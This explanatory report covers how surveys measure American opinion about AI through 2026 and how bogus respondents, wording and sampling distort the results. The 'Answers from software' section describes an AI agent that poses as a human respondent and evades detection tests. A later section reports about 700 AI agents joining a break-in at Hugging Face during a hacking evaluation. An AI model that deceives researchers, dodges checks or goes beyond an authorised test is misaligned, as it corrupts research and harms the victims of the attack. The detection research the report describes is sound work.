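The results suggest that newcomers to the subject change their minds more easily. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. These groups are tiny, and people rated their familiarity only after the event. The study also did not survey people again later, and a first reaction can fade, as the shift in Dutch attitudes to nuclear energy partly did in the months after Chernobyl.

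Researchers could properly measure the effect of such a talk by admitting a random selection of applicants and, a month later, surveying all the applicants, including those turned away.

### When new adults replace old ones

National opinion can also move when nobody changes their mind, because older adults die and the teenagers who turn 18 may hold different views. Suppose that over ten years 15% of adults die and the same number turn 18. If 30% of those who died supported faster AI development and 60% of the newcomers do, overall support rises by 4.5 points. A panel that never adds members would not capture this change.

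Researchers can look for *cohort replacement* without a panel by sorting the respondents in each wave by year of birth. If each birth group, such as people born in the 1980s, gives the same answers in 2021 and 2031 but the national figure has moved, replacement is the likely cause. If every group's answers have moved, people have changed their minds. It's harder to say whether they did so because of events or because they grew older, since both happen between waves.

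Replacement is slow, so it can't explain much of the change in opinion about AI so far. In Monmouth's polls, it may have slightly reduced the rise in worry. Suppose one in eight adults in 2023 had joined the adult population since 2015, and 46% of these newcomers were worried, the same share as among all adults under 35. For the national figure to reach 55%, about 56% of the other adults must have been worried. If 44% of those other adults had been worried in 2015, like adults as a whole, the share worried rose by about 12 points in this group, compared with 11 nationally.

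### Eleven people a day

Annual surveys are too far apart to show when opinion changed, and pollsters can't time one to come just before an unpredictable event such as an accident. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, gets around this by surveying a few people every day. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes his automated system, which picks 11 Americans at random each day from about 90,000 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, scored from −3 to +3. Jones pays them 30 cents each, funds the project himself and publishes every answer. Between 18 April 2024 and 31 May 2026, 8,551 people took part.

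The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Jones's intervals for the difference between men and women imply a standard deviation of about 1.6. The table applies this to different lengths of time.

| Period | Answers | Margin around the average | Difference needed between two such periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 11 | ±0.97 | 1.4 |
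| Week | 77 | ±0.37 | 0.52 |
| Month | 330 | ±0.18 | 0.25 |
| Year | about 4,000 | ±0.05 | 0.07 |

One day of survey data is almost useless by itself, and comparing the weeks before and after an AI accident would reveal only a very large change in opinion. Two months of data can reveal a shift of a quarter of a step on the scale.

The average fell by 0.53, from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30. That is about twice the fall needed to distinguish a real change from noise with two months of data. Jones gives intervals of about ±0.05 around these averages, which look more than three times too narrow for 330 answers, but the fall is large enough to be clear even with wider intervals. Americans on Prolific still leaned towards support in May 2026, though by much less than two years earlier.

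Support appeared to rise in the first year of the series. In September 2024, Jones's company, Jason Jeffrey Jones Productions, announced that support had increased since the start. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), which used data up to that November, reported a rise from 0.99 to 1.16 but called the evidence equivocal. This was right, because 0.17 is less than the 0.25 needed to tell a real change from noise. The rise was probably real, though, because when Jones later fitted two joined straight lines to the full series, support climbed by 0.41 a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by 0.98 a year.

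The estimate of that turning point has a standard error of 19 days, so opinion probably turned between mid-March and late May 2025. That range assumes a sharp turn. If support levelled off over several months before it fell, there is no single date. Jones labels the analysis speculative.

Support fell faster among the young, by about 0.37 more per year at age 25 than at age 65 in the model. Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ in 2024, but Republicans have been more supportive since that December. The divergence over the whole series is too large to be chance, but its starting date is approximate because the monthly margin of error is about ±0.3 for a party with a third of the respondents. The reasons people gave for their answers also changed, and the odds that they mentioned water or electricity grew more than sixfold each year.

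The margins above assume random sampling, but Prolific users chose to sign up. Only 5% of the respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. If Prolific users were always slightly more positive about AI than other Americans, and by the same amount, the bias would not affect the trend. But if the mix of users changed, or more of them were bots, the results could change even if public opinion did not. The fall needs to be confirmed with a randomly recruited sample.

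Jones predicts that average support will be +0.01 in December 2026. Given the margin of error for a single month, any result between about −0.17 and +0.19 would be consistent with that prediction.

### Why polls from different firms shouldn't form one line

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long, and joining polls from different firms into a longer series can make differences between the polls look like changes in opinion. Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* illustrates this with a graph of the 2024 American presidential race that seems to show voters moving between April and September. The "April" figures actually came from Pew and the "September" figures from the New York Times, and both had surveyed registered voters at nearly the same time. The two polls differed by only three points overall, but by far more among particular groups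 of voters.

Polling firms recruit and weight respondents differently, and some push unsure respondents harder for an answer. These choices can affect results as much as sampling error does. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* analyzed 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that about 23% missed the result by more than the theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. Some of those misses occurred because voters changed their minds late. Polls of AI attitudes can't be checked against an election result, but if a firm keeps its methods fixed, much of its bias should cancel out when its successive surveys are compared. Changes within one firm's series are therefore usually more trustworthy than the levels it reports.

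Statisticians can combine polls from several firms by fitting a pooling model, which treats each result as the sum of opinion at the time, a constant offset for the firm, and random noise. Suppose firms A and B ask the same question in March, and A finds 50% worried while B finds 56%. Only B asks again in September, and it finds 57%. Comparing A's March poll with B's September poll shows a seven-point rise. The model attributes six of those points to the difference between the firms, which leaves a rise of one point. With many polls, the model estimates all the offsets and the trend together and gives larger samples more weight.

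The offsets show only how firms differ from one another. Modellers often set them to average zero, so if every firm overstated worry by five points, the pooled line would be five points too high. A firm's offset also stops being constant if the firm changes its methods, as Monmouth did when it moved most of its interviews off landlines.

A pooling model also can't make questions comparable if they measure different things. Worry about extinction, which Monmouth measures, and concern about AI in daily life, which Pew measures, can move in opposite directions, so a constant offset can't convert one into the other. If two firms never poll in the same period and no third firm's polls overlap with both, a seven-point gap between their results could come from a change in opinion, a difference in method, or both.

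## Can the answers be trusted?

Answers can change between two survey waves by far more than sampling error would explain, even if opinions haven't changed. Some people make up an answer on the spot because a pollster asks for one. Others understand "AI" differently from the people who answered the same question three years earlier. In an online survey, software may generate some of the answers.

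### Opinions made up on the spot

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers don't reflect any real opinion. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One item was about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers matched their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If they had been slowly changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have matched the 1958 ones better. Converse concluded that a small group held a firm opinion and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

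Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that a vague question can produce the same pattern among people who do have opinions, because they have to guess what the question means each time. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold considerations that point in different directions, and that their answers vary with whichever ones come to mind. Someone whose chatbot drafted a difficult letter that morning might sincerely say that AI will do more good than harm, and just as sincerely say the opposite a week later after reading about layoffs.

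Random answers mostly cancel out in a national trend, but anything that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction does not. If Zaller is right, a week of alarming headlines or a few leading questions earlier in the survey can shift the overall result.

People will give opinions on things that don't exist. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law they had made up. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Questions about licensing frontier AI could easily produce similarly uninformed opinions.

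Offering "don't know" reduces the problem, but some people who do have an opinion choose it to save effort. In a repeated survey, it's more important to treat "don't know" the same way in every wave. Suppose 40% support licensing, 20% oppose it and 40% choose "don't know". If the pollster drops that option from the next wave, support might rise to 65% and opposition to 35% without anyone changing sides.

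### How the wording changes the result

Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans on Prolific in April 2023 and weighted the results to match the population. It adapted questions from YouGov, Monmouth and a Harris poll for MITRE, a non-profit research contractor to the American government. Some results were close to those of the earlier polls, but others were very different.

| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
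|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Federal agency to regulate AI, like the one for drugs | Monmouth: 55% in favour, 41% against | 70% in favour, 21% against |
| More good or more harm from AI | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm, 46% equal | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% equal |
| Extinction caused by AI | YouGov, no time limit: 44% very or somewhat likely | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |

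The biggest discrepancy is on whether AI will do more good or harm. Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from than Monmouth did, which may have drawn people away from the middle answer. But that can't explain the whole difference, because among people who picked a side, 18% expected more good in Monmouth's poll and 61% did in Rethink Priorities' later one. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something more hostile than a chatbot.

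The samples could also explain part of the gap, because people who sign up for paid online studies may like technology more than most. Rethink Priorities found that where infrequent internet users differed from frequent ones, they tended to be more concerned about AI. Support for a federal agency differed by 15 points between the two polls even though the question's wording was nearly the same, which suggests that differences between the samples matter. But the polls were three months apart, and an open letter calling for a pause on AI research appeared in between.

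One version of YouGov's question about the pause said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote "some" and added that other technology leaders disagreed. That counterargument may not explain why Rethink Priorities found lower support, because one of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, so that finding is fairly safe, but the exact level of support is uncertain.

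Answers about extinction depend heavily on the time limit in the question. Among the same respondents, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. YouGov set no time limit, so some of its 44% may have been thinking of the distant future. It also offered different answer options, so its figure can't safely be compared directly with the other two.

A word like "concerned" can also mean several things. In a YouGov survey, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. They may have meant that it was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they often worried about it. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% said little or not at all.

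People may also hide a view they think would make them look foolish. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their view, or just that people are bad at guessing what others think.

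Many surveys ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with almost anything. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave one random group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and gave another group the reverse. A majority of each group agreed. It's safer to ask people to choose between two opposing statements. Jones's daily survey uses a single statement in favour of AI development, so it probably overstates support somewhat. This won't distort the trend if the tendency to agree stays constant.

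Offering a list of answers has an even stronger effect. In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. They asked another group to choose from four rarely mentioned problems, such as pollution and the quality of public schools, or name a different one. About 2% of the first group named any of the four, compared with 60% of the second. Many more people will therefore say they are worried about extinction in answer to a closed question about it than in answer to an open question about what worries them. Reading out a list of harms first can also make people more worried in general, because it brings those harms to mind.

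When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war. This format records only first choices, so AI would still get 4% if everyone else considered it the second most likely cause. Pollsters can learn more by asking an open-ended question first and then having people rate each danger separately.

### When "AI" comes to mean something else

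Even when a survey repeats a question word for word, respondents may understand it differently from year to year. In 2015, a respondent who heard "artificial intelligence" may well have thought of a robot from a film, in 2023 of ChatGPT, and in 2026 of an agent that browses the web and fills in forms.

Dreksler and colleagues point out that surveys also use words such as "algorithms", "robots" and "automation", and that it's unclear whether the public treats them as equivalent. In a 2018 study they cite, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans which applications used AI, robots, or both, and found that the choice of term made little difference. Dreksler and colleagues expect the link between AI and robots to change as people get used to tools like ChatGPT, so swapping the terms might affect answers more now than it did in 2018.

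A fixed definition of AI only partly solves this, because respondents who read "a computer system that writes text and answers questions" would think of a much more capable system in 2026 than in 2023. Dreksler and colleagues recommend keeping a core of consistent questions and rotating in new ones as issues arise.

*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of fixed cases that respondents rate on the same scale as their own answer. Gary King and colleagues used them in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans did, but many also rated their own say below that of a fictional citizen with no influence, so they were evidently using the scale differently. The researchers corrected for this by comparing people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the fictional citizens.

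Researchers could describe an email filter, a program that runs a company's accounts unsupervised, and a system that copies itself to avoid being shut down, then ask respondents to rate how dangerous each one is, along with "AI" in general. If the rating of AI rose between 2026 and 2029 while the ratings of the three descriptions stayed the same, people would probably be thinking of more dangerous systems when they heard "AI". If all four ratings rose, either people had become more worried or they had started using the scale differently. King's method assumes that the descriptions mean the same thing to everyone, which is harder to defend for a technology that people are still learning about.

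When a question's wording has to change, a pollster can link the old and new results with a split ballot like the Eurobarometer's, giving half the sample the old wording and half the new wording for at least one wave.

Bridging a change in wording makes the estimate of the total change in opinion less precise. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people with the old wording in 2023, 500 with each wording in 2026 and 1,000 with the new wording in 2029. The total change is the change from 2023 to 2026 under the old wording plus the change from 2026 to 2029 under the new one. Because each part uses only half of the 2026 interviews, the total must exceed about 7.6 points to be statistically significant, compared with 4.4 points for an unbroken series. A larger sample in the year of the change is worth the cost.

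### Respondents who don't mean what they say

Some people take online surveys only for the money and don't answer truthfully. In a Pew Research Center study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived abroad, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. These respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples and 1% of the samples recruited by post.

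These respondents lean towards positive answers, so their answers don't cancel out. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare. Removing them lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two percentage points in the opt-in panels and by four on a crowdsourcing website. It made little difference to the results on party affiliation or gun laws, where no answer was obviously positive.

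Bogus answers distort results most when the opinion being measured is rare. Suppose 6% of a sample is bogus and 80% of those people say "yes" to any question. If half of the genuine respondents say "yes", the result will be 52%, which is close to the true figure. If only 3% do, the result will be nearly 8%. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a randomly recruited sample, the figure was 3%. An opt-in poll that finds a small minority with an extreme view of AI deserves the same suspicion, particularly if the minority is young.

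Ordinary checks miss most of these people. In the 2020 study, 84% of them passed an attention check that told them which answer to choose. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three newer screening methods on an opt-in sample of 11,114 Americans. Before screening, 7% of the sample had answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, which almost no honest person would do.

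| Method | Share of sample removed | Share of the rest who said "yes" at least ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions about near-impossible things | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening before the survey | nearly half | 2% |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

The trap questions included whether people had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. Matching people to voter records backfired because honest people were more likely to withhold their names and addresses. Trap questions removed the fewest people and worked best on this measure, so they are probably the best of the three methods for an opt-in survey of AI attitudes. A pollster who adds them partway through a series should report results with and without them for at least one wave. Otherwise, support for positively phrased statements may appear to fall.

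### Answers from software

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent gives a language model an invented age, education, income and home state, and stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It imitates human reading speeds and types with plausible errors. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. It also refused nearly all the tasks that would have exposed it as a machine, such as reciting the Constitution.

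Westwood then calculated how few fake answers could switch the leader in a close poll. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, with about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 would have been enough. An attacker would first have to get fake accounts into the sample. Westwood did not show that anyone had done this, and he acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure of how common AI fraud was.

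Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he overstated the danger, because finishing a survey after someone provides the link is much easier for an agent than keeping up a credible account for months under a platform's checks. They also object that he didn't release his code. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Their distinction is still useful, because a person who has a chatbot polish an answer is a different problem from a fake person.

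Estimates of how often chatbots answer online surveys vary a lot. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded preprint in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detection tool had correctly sorted 249 test surveys by humans and chatbots, but outside researchers can't check the tool, and Prolific profits from confidence in online samples.

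Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* because they also tested 211 people in person. Their five best tests included checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text, so these figures aren't a direct count of AI agents. Most of the samples also had only around 100 people.

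The tests caught every AI agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. An agent whose designer had full knowledge of them evaded every test the designer tried to beat, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) conclude in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that cost is currently the main protection, which they don't find reassuring because AI agents keep getting cheaper.

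Surveys about AI may be especially vulnerable to contamination. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04. The difference could come from software that answers favourably about AI or from people who use AI to cheat and see nothing wrong with it. Either would make the public look more comfortable with AI than it is.

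A growing share of automated answers could also create a false trend. Suppose half of all Americans support AI development every year, while 80% of automated answers do. If the automated share of a survey grows from 2% to 20%, measured support will rise from 50.6% to 56%. With 1,000 respondents per wave, that rise would be statistically significant, and a larger sample would make the false trend look more certain. If the platform then removed the fake accounts, support would seem to drop.

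Automated answers probably don't explain the fall in support that Jones measured on Prolific between 2024 and 2026. If such answers favour AI, they would have made the fall look smaller than it was. Even if 6% of his respondents had switched from typical human answers to the most hostile possible answer, the average would have dropped by only 0.24, less than half of the 0.53 he found.

Random recruitment is the best available defence. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026) estimates that someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in polls, while a member of Pew's own pool, who can't open a second account, could earn about $22. Face-to-face interviews, which two of the longest-running American surveys use, almost eliminate the problem, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. Strict identity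 checks would help opt-in platforms too, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers and political minorities might refuse them, making the samples less representative.

Open questions are becoming a less reliable way to catch careless respondents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but researchers who ask people what worries them about AI can't assume that respondents answer in their own words.

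### Polls with a sponsor

A sponsor such as the AI Policy Institute can influence a poll's results without faking anything. An early question about AI disasters can raise support for regulation in a later one, so readers need to see the full questionnaire in the order respondents saw it. They also need to know who was in the sample and how the pollster weighted it. If a sponsor publishes the results of only some questions, the unpublished results may be the ones that didn't support its position.

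A headline can mislead even when the full results are public. Dreksler and colleagues point out that in the 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, people who saw more risks in AI outnumbered those who saw more benefits by two to one. A campaigner could truthfully report that ratio and leave out the largest group, who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

The Harris poll for MITRE found in November 2022 that 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI. Two months later, Monmouth, which was not polling for a client, found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate it. The 27-point gap can't be assumed to come from MITRE's sponsorship, because the samples differed and "government regulation" is vaguer than a new agency and easier to support. To isolate the effect of a sponsor's wording, a pollster would need a split ballot that compares it with a neutral version.

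## How have views of AI's risks and benefits changed?

Americans became clearly more negative about AI between 2021 and 2026, but the timing differs between surveys. Concern about AI in daily life jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, while expectations of job losses were still rising in 2026. Concern about human extinction fell for more than a year, then partly recovered.

### Concern about AI in daily life

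Pew Research Center's yearly question about AI in daily life also lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited. The last two columns show the "more concerned" share in two age groups.

| Wave | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
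| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when "more concerned" rose 14 points, the middle answer fell ten and "more excited" fell five. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December wave, and the open letter calling for a pause on AI research appeared the following spring. Pew's data can't show whether people reacted to ChatGPT or to the warnings about it.

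In its first wave, in 2021, Pew explained what AI programs do before asking how people felt about them. It later dropped the explanation. The "more concerned" share changed by only one point, so the new wording probably had little effect, unless it offset a real change in opinion.

Since August 2023 the share has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier waves were about as precise, two results must differ by more than 2.5 points for the difference to be significant, and no two of the last four results differ by that much.

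The national figure stayed flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* emphasises the rise among the young, a majority of whom are now more concerned than excited for the first time, but the fall among the middle-aged is nearly as large. Neither change is likely to be noise, because even with 500 people per age group in each wave and a design effect of 1.5, the threshold for statistical significance would be 7.6 points. People moving in and out of the 50 to 64 group can't explain much of the fall either, since about four in five of those in it in 2023 were still in it in 2026.

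Americans may be unusually wary of AI. Concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). This comparison of levels doesn't show whether concern has also risen abroad. Repeated national surveys, such as the British government's trackers and MeMo:KI in Germany, are better for identifying trends.

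### Extinction and the effects on society

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% among 1,989 adults that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs reported 36% among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, when YouGov polled 1,112 adult citizens.

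The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. The April polls came just after the open letter, and people had presumably stopped thinking about it by the end of the following year. The six-point rise in 2025 is much less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for the June poll. If the March poll was equally precise, a change between the two would have to exceed 5.7 points to be statistically significant.

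YouGov also checked whether earlier questions had inflated the first result. In the first April poll, it had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. In a second poll a few days later, it mentioned those risks only after the extinction question and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. It again found that 46% were concerned.

The polls may still overstate how concerned people are. In the second poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine possible causes on YouGov's list. Some of these people may say yes to almost anything, which probably inflates the level of concern more than it distorts the trend.

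YouGov has also asked whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. YouGov (2026) found a similar share, 46%, in a poll of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April 2026.

Support for AI development in Jones's daily survey peaked in the spring of 2025, which fits this timing well. But both surveys rely on people who signed themselves up, and responses to Pew's question showed no rise in concern between August 2024 and June 2025.

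The shares of YouGov respondents who were very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of human creativity, deepfakes and fewer face-to-face meetings also each rose by five points between March and June 2025. These increases are weaker evidence of a change in opinion than four independent results would be, because the same people answered all four questions in each survey. If the June sample happened to include more worried people, all four shares would have risen together.

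### Everyday worry, quality of life and jobs

Everyday worry about AI has risen in Rethink Priorities' surveys. In April 2023, 28% of respondents worried at least a fair amount. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024) reports 41% among 4,890 adults surveyed in the summer of 2024. The figure was 44% among about 5,600 adults surveyed between February and April 2025.

The researchers summarise such changes with the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later wave worries more than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, with ties split evenly. If nothing has changed, it is 50%. Comparing 2025 with April 2023 gives 59%, and with June 2023 gives 57%, so worry had risen, but not dramatically. Comparing 2025 with 2024 gives only 51% (interval 50% to 52%). The researchers suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but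 wanted another wave before drawing that conclusion.

Research!America, a group that commissions yearly surveys about health and science, asks people to choose between two statements: that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives, or that it presents "significant risks" to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or misused data. Its *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the risk statement rose from about 33% to 49%, while the share choosing the benefit statement fell from about 52% to 43%.

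It's not clear how long this took. Research!America dates the first wave to 2020 in its chart but to August 2023 in the note under it. The latest wave was in January 2026, so the change took either more than five years or about two and a half.

Among people who chose a statement, the share choosing risk rose from about 39% to 53%, so the fall in unsure answers doesn't account for the change. Research!America attributes the change to people learning more about AI, but the question doesn't measure what people know. In 2026, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the risk statement, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Such a wide gap between neighbouring age groups is odd, and may mean that the subgroups were small.

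Expectations of job losses have risen in three series that use random samples:

- Pew found that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.
- Gallup asks about the next ten years, and found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.
- Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

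Workers are much less worried about their own jobs, and that worry has barely changed. YouGov found that 35% were concerned in July 2023 that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026. Many people apparently expect AI to take other people's jobs, or to take their own too far in the future to worry about now.

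### Why did some series rise while others stayed flat?

The table compares the first and latest values mentioned above. The sample sizes are for the latest wave.

| Series and answer | First value | Latest value | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% (November 2021) | 52% (June 2026) | 3,488, random |
| Pew Research Center: fewer jobs | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | 3,488, random |
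| Gallup: fewer jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | 3,270, random |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | 1,397, random |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (June 2025) | 1,112, opt-in |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | 34% (December 2024) | 46% (April 2026) | 1,099, opt-in |
| Rethink Priorities: worried at least a fair amount | 28% (April 2023) | 44% (early 2025) | about 5,600, weighted |
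| Research!America: risks to quality of life | about 33% (2020 or 2023) | 49% (January 2026) | size not published with the trend |

The surveys disagree partly because they started at different times. Pew's main question shows a large rise only because Pew began asking it before 2023. YouGov first asked its extinction question at what may have been a peak in concern, so the long-run change looks like a small fall even though concern rose after March 2025.

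Pew asked about both concern and jobs in August 2024 and June 2026. Concern went from 51% to 52%, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven percentage points. In each wave, the same people answered both questions at the same time, so neither differences between samples nor the news that week can explain the contrast.

The wording of Pew's main question probably matters more. It records whether people are more concerned or more excited, but not how strong either feeling is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Someone whose concern and excitement have both grown may still say they feel both equally. Rethink Priorities offers five answers, from "not at all" to "nearly all the time", so its question can detect growing worry among people who were already worried. That may be why it found a clear rise between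 mid-2023 and mid-2024. Some of that rise could also have happened before Pew's August 2023 wave.

A weaker explanation is that too few people remain who could still become concerned. In 2026, 46% of Americans were still at least as excited as concerned, and the rise among under-30s shows that opinion could still move. More plausibly, the people who were easiest to alarm became concerned in 2023, and the rest need a stronger reason.

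YouGov also asked about extinction, while Pew asked about daily life. A layoff at a local company might make someone expect fewer jobs without making them fear extinction. For most of the time between late 2023 and the end of 2024, concern about extinction was probably falling in YouGov's polls while concern about daily life held steady in Pew's.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Technology leaders later called publicly for AI development to slow down.

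Pew's latest wave ended two weeks before the break-in, so it can't show its effect. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which interviews randomly chosen Americans by telephone and asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). In September, the figures were 53% and 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

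A large and lasting change is unlikely. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March. If the September poll was about as large and both had a design effect of 1.5, the share expecting harm probably fell by no more than 6.5 points or rose by no more than 2.5. By comparison, the accident at Three Mile Island initially shifted opinion on building new nuclear plants by roughly 12 points.

The comparison could have missed some kinds of change. Worry could have jumped in July and faded by September. People may also have become more afraid of rogue AI agents without expecting more harm in their own daily lives, since few would have noticed the attack on Hugging Face if the news hadn't covered it.

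Reuters/Ipsos asked more directly whether AI puts the future of humankind at risk. In October 2026, 62% of voters thought it did, about the same as in August 2025. But the polls were 14 months apart, so concern could have fallen before the summer of 2026 and risen again after it.

That autumn, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac reported no earlier result for this question, so it is unclear whether concern had risen. Comparing the 73% with YouGov's 43% from 2025 doesn't settle this, because the two polls worded their questions differently. People are much more likely to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, as Quinnipiac put it, than that it "will cause" the end of the human race, as YouGov did.

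Roser treats the 73% as people who believe there is such a risk, but Quinnipiac's question, like Monmouth's, measured only concern. Two weeks later, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post came closer to measuring likelihood. It asked 2,545 randomly recruited adults about the risks of AI's growth, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More than twice as many, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

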